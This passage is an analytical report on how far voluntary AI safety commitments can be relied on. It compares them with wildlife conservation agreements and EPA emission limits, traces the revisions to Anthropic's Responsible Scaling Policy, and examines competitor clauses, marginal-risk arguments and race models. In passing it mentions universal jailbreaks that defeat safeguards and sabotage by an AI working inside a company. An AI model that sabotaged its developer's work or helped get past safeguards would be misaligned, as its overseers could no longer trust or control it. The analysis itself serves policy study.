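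High participation doesn't make a voluntary measure effective, so effectiveness needs a separate test. Voluntary agreements still covered nearly 85 per cent of the dunes sagebrush lizard's range in New Mexico, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *service lists dunes sagebrush lizard* (2024). But the protected buffer around the dunes was only 30 metres wide, so companies continued to build close to them and broke up the habitat. Similarly, an AI developer could keep a promise to test every model and learn little if the tests were too easy.

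The case also shows the limits of planning to reconsider a decision. The Service could reverse its decision but could not restore the dunes, which take centuries or millennia to form, and nobody has managed to recreate the lost habitat. In court, the environmental groups had warned that the Service's limited resources would make it slow to act if the plan failed, and twelve years passed between the withdrawal and the listing. A developer that publishes a model's weights faces a similar problem because it cannot recall the copies other people have made.

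The listing lasted only about two years. Texas sued, and a settlement on 21 July 2026 ended the lizard's federal protection (WTOP News, *Paxton lawsuit prompts end of federal endangered species protection for Texas lizard*, 2026). The judge wrote that the Service had failed to consider habitat restoration properly, and Service officials themselves had described their analysis as incomplete and possibly inaccurate (FOX 7 Austin, *West Texas lizard loses endangered-species protections after court ruling*, 2026). The Service expects to reassess the lizard within two years. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, appealed the court's decision in August (*Appeal Aims to Keep Dunes Sagebrush Lizards Protected in Texas, New Mexico*, 2026).

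This makes the 2024 findings on restoration less reliable, including the claim that some of the members' work to offset damage did little good. But the judge's stated reason does not contradict the evidence that enrolment fell or that the Service lacked information about what members were doing. The settlement also shows that governments can withdraw binding protections, so an assessor who asks how long a company's promise will last should ask the same about the law that might replace it.

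### A factory's potential to emit

Air pollution regulators in the United States use a measure called *potential to emit*, which is the amount a factory could release rather than the amount it usually does. Suppose stricter rules apply to any factory that could emit 10 tons or more of a pollutant a year. One factory would emit 15 tons if it ran all the time, but its owner runs it half the time, which keeps emissions to 7.5 tons, and promises to continue. The factory avoids the stricter rules only if the regulator counts that promise. Otherwise, the regulator treats it as a 15-ton factory, regardless of its past emissions.

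The EPA accepted such limits only if they were "federally enforceable", meaning that both the EPA and private citizens could enforce them. A limit that only a state could enforce did not count. Relying on states alone was risky because they might compete for factories by offering lax standards. In *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1995), industry groups argued that the EPA had exceeded its authority by applying this restriction to hazardous air pollutants.

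The court found that the EPA had not adequately explained why only federally enforceable limits should count. The agency had to show how federal enforceability made state controls more effective or drop the requirement, but the court left the regulations in force in the meantime. Later that year, in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit (1995) went further and struck down regulations with a similar restriction. After the first ruling, the EPA issued an interim policy that acknowledged the court's finding. It intended the policy to last until January 1997, or longer if the agency needed more time to revise its rules.

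The dispute was about the difference between who can enforce a limit and whether the limit works. A state inspector who checks a factory every week may control its emissions better than a federal agency that never visits. Federal enforceability is easier to verify than effectiveness, because an official can establish it by reading a permit, but it is only indirect evidence that emissions will stay low. The EPA could still use this evidence, but the court required it to explain the connection between federal enforceability and low emissions.

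The rulings do little to support a company that wants credit for a bare promise. They required the EPA to justify ignoring controls that a state could enforce, but did not require it to accept limits that nobody could enforce. An AI developer could use this distinction to argue that an enforceable contract with an outside reviewer should count even if no government is a party to it. Its argument would be much weaker for a safety framework that it can rewrite whenever it likes.

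Applied to AI, potential to emit would be the risk from a model if the company stopped using every safeguard it could not be forced to keep. This is close to the no-credit figure of 3.7 per cent in the worked example, although it would also exclude existing safeguards that the company is free to remove. A developer that had voluntarily run a good filter for two years would get no credit for it. This overstates today's risk, since the filter is blocking attacks. But it is a sensible way to decide whether the developer needs a binding rule, because it measures what the developer would be free to do without one.

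### Where the approaches agree and differ

| | *Daley* ruling | 2003 species policy | EPA's rule before the 1995 rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Measures already in operation that someone can enforce | Written measures, including voluntary and future ones, if the agencies are certain enough of them | Limits that the federal government can enforce |
| Main evidence | Legal force and current operation | Resources, participation, schedule, monitoring and likely effect | A federally enforceable limit |
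| If a promise falls short | The agency gives it no weight | It contributes nothing to the case against listing | The regulator ignores the limit |
| What happened next | The agency listed the salmon | The agency accepted the Texas plan in 2012 and reported in 2024 that it had underperformed | The court told the EPA to justify the rule or drop it |

All three approaches require more than a sincere statement of intent, and none discounts a promise according to the chance that the company will keep it. An agency deciding whether to list a species needs a yes or no answer. An AI assessor who only has to estimate a risk can give a promise partial credit, but a regulator deciding whether to waive a safeguard faces much the same yes-or-no choice as the species agencies.

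The main disagreement is over whether a measure must be enforceable. Stewart and the EPA held that it must, though Stewart, unlike the EPA, did not require that the federal government be able to enforce it. The species policy accepts other evidence instead, such as funding, enrolled participants and a monitoring programme. In the lizard case, this evidence showed fairly well what companies had done by 2012, when a listing was imminent, but was a much poorer guide to what they would do over the following decade, when the pressure had eased. AI assessors have the opposite worry, that companies will behave well in calm conditions and badly in a race. In both cases, the evidence comes from conditions unlike those in which the promise has to hold.

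How an agency withdraws credit also matters. Once the Fish and Wildlife Service had accepted the Texas plan, the lizard remained unlisted until the Service gathered new evidence and completed another listing process. Poor information about what members were doing made that harder, to the lizard's detriment. A regulator could instead give credit that expires after a fixed period, perhaps a year, unless the company shows that the measure is still in place and working. Falling participation or missing reports would then end the credit automatically, and the company would have to justify restoring it.

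## How easily can AI companies withdraw their commitments?

An AI company can usually withdraw a safety commitment by publishing a new version of the document that contains it. The best-recorded example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, the policy included a promise to pause development if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise after 29 months, and had revised the policy eight times by July 2026. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

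The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists nine versions:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Broader exception, less prescriptive tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New danger thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
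| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker protection against theft by employees |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause promise dropped; public roadmap and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that the company may still consider pausing |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for an outside trust over external reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

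### The promise to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures. "Scaling" here means training more capable models.

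Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect against weapons advice and theft of the model's weights, but they could not be put in place immediately. Anthropic could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

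This wording is much firmer than the "may consider" that Stelling and colleagues found in other companies' pause commitments. But Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

### The escape clause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (1.0) already allowed the company to relax its rules in response to another developer's actions, but only in an "extreme emergency". The company's example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence.

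The second major version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. The other developer no longer had to be malicious, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent, so an ordinary commercial rival with a capable, poorly protected model could trigger the exception.

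To use the broader clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. But the clause was in a footnote, while the opening summary described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the footnote made all the commitments conditional in principle. They also say that many people took the pause promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

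### A weaker security standard in May 2025

Anthropic withdrew one promise about future safety levels and weakened part of its ASL-3 standard in the two months before it first activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time it had models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have had to say what would trigger ASL-4 before it built an ASL-3 model. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy instead promised to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat levels.

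The weakened standard concerned insiders, meaning employees who might steal a model's weights. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required controls against most insider risk and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for, or coerced by, a foreign state. Version 2.2 (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders. Its opening summary still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and did not mention the change.

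In the changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. Because few employees could steal a model, the company thought they made little difference to the risk. The other danger that called for ASL-3 security was AI that automates research. There, Anthropic was mainly concerned about sabotage by the AI inside the company, which does not require theft.

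This is a real argument about risk, but it has a gap, because an employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could run an unguarded copy. Anthropic judged that route less likely than a jailbreak but gave no figures. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, later wrote that stopping sophisticated technical staff with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Under a strict reading of version 2.1, a company in that position would have needed equally good interim measures or a pause, but Anthropic changed the standard. An assessor who had credited the company with "ASL-3 security" in April would have had to check in June what the term still covered.

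### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the company's promise to pause. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

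Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore used its ordinary power to amend the policy instead of the escape clause, which meant it did not have to find that a rival had behaved dangerously. Even carefully worded exceptions do little to limit a company that can rewrite the whole policy more easily than it can meet their conditions.

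Before the rewrite, Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protection against theft by state-level attackers was a requirement for the most advanced research capabilities and is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, along with references to cyber operations. Anthropic gives no reason for these removals in the policy, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

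None of this switched off a safeguard. The ASL-3 protections stayed in place, and the company promised to keep them whatever its rivals did.

### What Anthropic promises now

The present policy contains promises of different strengths, and Anthropic is fairly open about which is which.

Anthropic's firmest commitments are the plans it expects to achieve "regardless of what any other company does". For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it will maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, though their details may change. These protections include filters at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who may bypass them, and continual attempts to break them. Anthropic also commits to procedures such as publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and investigating staff reports that it has broken the policy.

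Anthropic says the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are "not hard commitments", but that it will openly grade its progress toward them. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to make one easier simply because it is failing to reach it.

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of having, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find them. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Outsiders can compare the promise with the reported result because the goal had a date and a test, and the company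 kept the original wording online. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the method lowers the risk only to the extent that the company uses what it finds to strengthen the filters.

The weakest category is the list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. This list contains the most ambitious safeguards in the document. At the highest threshold, where AI could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use their models or stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its AI development closely, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. A few other promises depend on what competitors do.

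Anthropic's firm promises therefore mainly cover dangers it already has safeguards for. For more capable models, it mostly promises to do research, report its findings and recommend what everyone should do. If most of the danger comes from future models, as most of it came from the race in the worked example, the firmest promises apply where there is less risk to remove.

Anthropic's promise about pausing is now very weak. Since version 3.1 of its policy, the company has said it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when none of its competitor-dependent commitments applies, which leaves the decision entirely to the company. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not keep its firmest promises.

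### Keeping a safeguard or reporting the change

After a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic can comply with the policy either by keeping its practice in line with the description or by recording noteworthy changes and reporting them, generally in the next Risk Report. It should also make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

This makes a description more useful than an ordinary company statement, since someone at Anthropic must keep track of departures from it. But Anthropic is mainly promising to disclose those departures, and it may do so late. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic relaxed a monitoring system the day after the date a report describes, it could comply with the rule and not tell the public for about seven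 months. The policy requires reports between the regular ones when new models raise the risk significantly, but not when the company drops a safeguard.

The separate promise to keep protection at least as strong should prevent this for the weapons filters. For other safeguards, an assessor who needs to know sooner would have to ask Anthropic directly or arrange for someone to check.

### Who can change the policy

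Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to oversee its mission. The trust cannot veto changes, but it must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers.

The required notice has also become shorter. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to publish a new version before any changes took effect, but version 3.4 allows it to publish on the same day. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, the day it took effect. Even the agreement on Oregon's salmon, which Judge Stewart thought too easy to abandon, required 30 days' notice.

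Some staff knew that a rewrite was under discussion long before the public did. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as saying that many colleagues could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025. Karnofsky has said that he spent about a year pressing for the change, and he offers this as evidence that the company cannot simply revise the policy whenever it likes. His account does suggest that the change was hard to make in practice. But for most of that year, outsiders were reading a promise to pause while people inside the company were already discussing whether to keep it.

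Anthropic must also record the differences between versions in its changelog. Most entries are useful because they describe specific changes and often give reasons. But the entry for version 3.0, the largest revision, only describes the update as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to an explanation elsewhere.

A company can also weaken a promise by redefining what triggers it. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. The second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed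 it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. But the same threshold determines when some outside review becomes compulsory, so changing the definition can delay that review.

Other companies' joint promises are no harder to amend, since under the Seoul commitments they need only publish their reasons. For four of the twelve revisions that Zhu studied, the company did not even publish an account of what it had changed. Anthropic's changelog is good by comparison.

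### Was it ever a commitment?

Some of the policy's critics think Anthropic was right to drop the pause promise but wrong to have made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable". He also said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them, and that people who break promises should be held accountable. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was glad the company admitted the change openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later, but he concluded that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, said he had never believed in the policy.

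An earlier exchange shows how disagreement arose over what Anthropic had promised. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and quoted the pause promise. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he maintained that he had only been describing its conditions and had not claimed they would never change. The original wording supports him on the first point. But a critic who wanted to know whether Anthropic would really pause needed to know whether the conditions would change, and nothing in the policy stopped the company from changing them.

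Thomas conceded more, writing that no version of the policy explained what a "commitment" meant in a document the company expected to amend. He thought Anthropic and many of its employees, including himself, had made the promises sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

This could have done harm even if no model was ever unsafe. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic's staff had used the apparently firm commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment but questioned whether it had made regulation less likely. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the company got many of the benefits of a binding promise without being bound, much as in the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

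Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change on safety grounds. He thinks the old policy worked well for ASL-3, where the target was ambitious but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required cooperation from teams across the company that had other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy.

Most people, however, understood the next levels to require protection against the best state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought that models might need it within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it that quickly without stopping or severely restricting development, perhaps for years. The policy therefore gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below the threshold, whatever the evidence. It also risked diverting effort from achievable improvements to grand projects with little chance of success.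 Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

His account is good evidence that the old promise was having bad effects, since he had worked on the policy for well over a year, though he was also defending his own redesign. But it does not show that removing the pause was the only remedy. Staff were under pressure because the company itself had to make the finding that would halt its business. Having an outside reviewer decide would have reduced that pressure and kept the promise. It would not have addressed his other objection, that if one careful company paused, a less careful one might take the lead.

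Williams and Freund reach a more mixed conclusion. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and rely on the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because the second would have encouraged the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Yet they expect dropping the promise to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They think breaking the promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that the company will attract less if it admits high risk in a Risk Report and justifies continuing.

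These two views are compatible. Suppose the old promise had a 10 per cent chance of producing a pause when a model was too dangerous. Dropping it then increases the risk slightly. But an assessor who had put the chance at 50 per cent was badly wrong, and the company's candour in dropping the promise makes their estimate of the risk much more accurate.

Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic could have promised more without making its promises depend on rivals, for example by setting a minimum budget or number of staff for its roadmap goals. They add that if the real problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. Its chief executive did set out principles for AI legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Williams and Freund also worry that rivals will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without adding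 anything like the Risk Reports.

### What an assessor can credit

A risk assessment should count the ASL-3 protections as reducing risk today to the extent that tests of the filters and security controls show they stop attacks. The promise to maintain them justifies assuming that much of this benefit will last for a few months, since Anthropic kept them through a rewrite that removed much else, and dropping them would break one of its clearest remaining promises. But the May 2025 change is a reason to count specific protections, such as a filter that blocks a known share of attacks, rather than rely on the label "ASL-3".

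The reporting rules lower the risk only indirectly, by helping other people react. A regulator that reads each Risk Report can restore a control when Anthropic weakens a safeguard, if it still has the power to do so and the harm has not already happened. If credit for a commitment expires, the due date of the next Risk Report is a natural expiry date. The credit should lapse sooner if the company changes the relevant text, since the policy can change on the day of publication.

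A roadmap goal deserves credit once the company has met it and the result strengthens a safeguard. Before that, a goal with a date, a test and a record of progress is some evidence that the work will happen. Such a goal has several of the features that the American wildlife agencies look for in a conservation plan, but it meets few of their other requirements, such as a high level of certainty about funding.

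Promises about distant models should get very little credit. An assessor who relied on the pause promise in September 2023 for a model due three years later would have seen it withdrawn seven months before that date. One example cannot establish a yearly rate of withdrawal, but it shows that a company can sincerely value a promise, build real safeguards because of it, and still withdraw it before the most demanding part applies. Such promises should get substantially more credit only if the company gives someone outside it the power to refuse an amendment.

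## What is a commitment worth if it depends on competitors?

A promise that depends on competitors can lapse because of what a rival does. It can also encourage rivals to be cautious, because a company loses less by adopting safeguards if it expects others to match them. Before counting such a promise as reducing risk at all, an assessor has to estimate how likely its condition is to hold when the danger is greatest.

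### Anthropic's three scenarios

In an appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to doing more in three situations that depend on its competitors' conduct. The first two concern *highly capable* models, which meet the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The third could apply to any model.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
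| All capable rivals have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

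None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards. In that case Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all careful, so it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. In the worked example, 81 per cent of the risk lay in this kind of close race. If the developer in that example promised to run its weapons filter only in calm conditions, and kept its word 95 per cent of the time, the credit would fall from 29 per cent to about 13 per cent. The residual risk would be 3.2 per cent, against 3.7 per cent with no promise.

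The commitment to delay while in the lead is also limited, because delaying uses up the lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and stopped, its rivals would catch up in about eight months, and the obligation would end before then, once Anthropic decided its lead was no longer significant. The commitment could allow some months of safety work, but it does not guarantee that the work will be finished.

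The commitment to match careful rivals applies only if all of them are careful. If each rival has an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating strong safeguards, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 51 per cent with three rivals and 26 per cent with six. The true chance could be higher or lower, since companies influence one another.

Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment. Because the conditions require "clear" or "strong" evidence, uncertainty tends to release it from the commitments. A rival that keeps good safeguards secret has the same effect on the commitments as a rival with no safeguards. If Anthropic had instead assumed that its rivals were careful unless it had strong evidence otherwise, the same lack of information would have kept the commitments in force.

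If every leading developer adopts the second commitment while none can yet make a strong argument that its models are safe, each will be waiting for evidence about the others, and none will have to act. The commitment can help preserve a high standard that everyone has reached, but it can't make them reach it. The third commitment does more to spread safeguards from one company to the next, though only those that take few resources to copy.

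### Clauses in other companies' policies

A rival's progress can also be a reason to hold back. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether a project met those conditions, when it had the most to lose by agreeing that it did.

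The competitor clauses in companies' safety frameworks more often allow them to do less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with highly dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

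The last of these conditions is weak when the rival is very careless. If the rival's filter stops no attacks, OpenAI could meet the condition with a filter that stops one in ten. The main constraint therefore has to be the limit on overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself. The duty to announce the change is more useful to an assessor, who would at least know when to stop giving the commitment credit.

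The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader and vaguer condition. The company recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and says they would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted similar ones. It also says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them, but doesn't specify how many rivals would have to fall short, or by how much.

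Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, builds a comparison with other models into its risk threshold. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it cannot reduce the risk. If a rival's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable the scenario and so falls below the threshold. Meta could then continue development without lowering a safeguard or announcing a change.

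All three clauses come from 2025 texts, so an assessor should check the version in force before relying on any of them.

### The marginal-risk argument

These clauses assume that a company should be responsible only for its marginal risk. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

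For a single decision, this can be right, since withholding a model that attackers can easily replace protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. But the argument fails when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models without filters. The chance of an attack this year is 5 per cent if at least one such model is available and 1 per cent if none is. Each developer can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its own model would leave the other four available. The five reports would therefore add up to zero, even though the models together raise the chance of an attack by four percentage points.

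The argument works in this example because attackers can switch from one model to another. It is much weaker for accidents, because an accident avoided at one developer does not happen at another instead. If each of the five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, this falls to 7.8 per cent. Almost all of that developer's absolute risk is therefore also marginal risk, even though most of the total comes from its rivals.

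Much also depends on the word "unavoidably". A developer that drops its filter may encourage others to drop theirs, and it should count the resulting risk as partly its own. A calculation that holds rivals' behaviour fixed omits that risk.

Anthropic has some checks on its own use of the argument. For each threat, its Risk Reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also describe:

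- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on their own.

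These rules make it harder for Anthropic to hide a high absolute risk behind a low marginal one. But they don't set a level of absolute risk at which it must stop, and a marginal-risk argument that plays only a minor role needs no extra approval. An assessor can use the absolute figure directly, whatever Anthropic concludes from the marginal one.

### Do rivals copy each other's carelessness?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race to develop a technology. After dropouts and exclusions, their main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

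In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If the rival chose Safe, it paid 2.4 units of experimental money instead of 1, and if the rival chose Unsafe, it paid 2 instead of 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they were level.

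A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The data did not support the researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their positive findings are exploratory.

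Most clearly, players responded to their rivals. For a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round and was roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. But the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in another statistical model, which accounted for each pair's general tendency to choose Unsafe. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks.

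The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Simpler versions assumed that position mattered equally whatever the players had just done. In those, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though this could also be chance.

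The players in this experiment risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI company would mostly harm other people. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less often people would choose Unsafe without one. It gives some support to the worry that carelessness spreads, but very little basis for estimating how strongly a real laboratory would react to a careless rival.

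A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards after a rival does so makes that reaction company policy. The clause may still be better than an unwritten reaction if it requires the company to confirm the facts and announce the change first.

Copying can also keep both sides safe. Fernández Domingos and Han built a small evolutionary model of the game, in which more successful strategies spread. Two players who start with Safe and then copy each other will stay safe. This strategy did best when the maximum risk to an unsafe player was 90 per cent. At 60 per cent, players did better by starting with Unsafe and then copying, and at 10 per cent by always choosing Unsafe. In this model, starting safe and then copying succeeds only if the risk to an unsafe player is high enough.

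### One laboratory's restraint and a common rule

The marginal-risk argument implies that one developer achieves little by holding back alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on risk ceilings and deadlines, estimates how much this would achieve.

Gan's model has three laboratories, each dividing its computing power between capability research, safety research and services for customers. It covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and 5 per cent on safety research, and the period lasts 18 months. The chance of catastrophe during those months is 75 per cent, and a catastrophe would wipe out the value of all three companies. Going more slowly gives safety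 research more time but also means more months with dangerous systems.

Each laboratory has to decide whether another month of delay is worthwhile. Delay postpones its earnings and reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize, while the benefit of a lower risk goes to all three. Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a racing laboratory will accept it:

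hurdle = *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of laboratories (3), and *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent). *κ* measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning (7.5 per cent), and *π* is the prize's share of what the laboratories stand to gain (0.5). The hurdle is therefore 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. If a common rule slowed all three laboratories, none would fall behind and they would count the whole hazard. They would accept a month's delay for a 0.25 per cent reduction in the hazard.

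The resulting risks are:

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All race, with 5% of computing power on safety | 75.0% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule, the others race | 57% |
| All race, with 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months, 5% on safety | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay, 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay, 25% on safety | 4.1% |

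Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk by about 21 percentage points, but the laboratories also accelerate capability research, raising it from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power and leaving none for customers. An assessor who credited a safety budget without checking whether the company had also accelerated would overestimate how much the budget reduces the risk.

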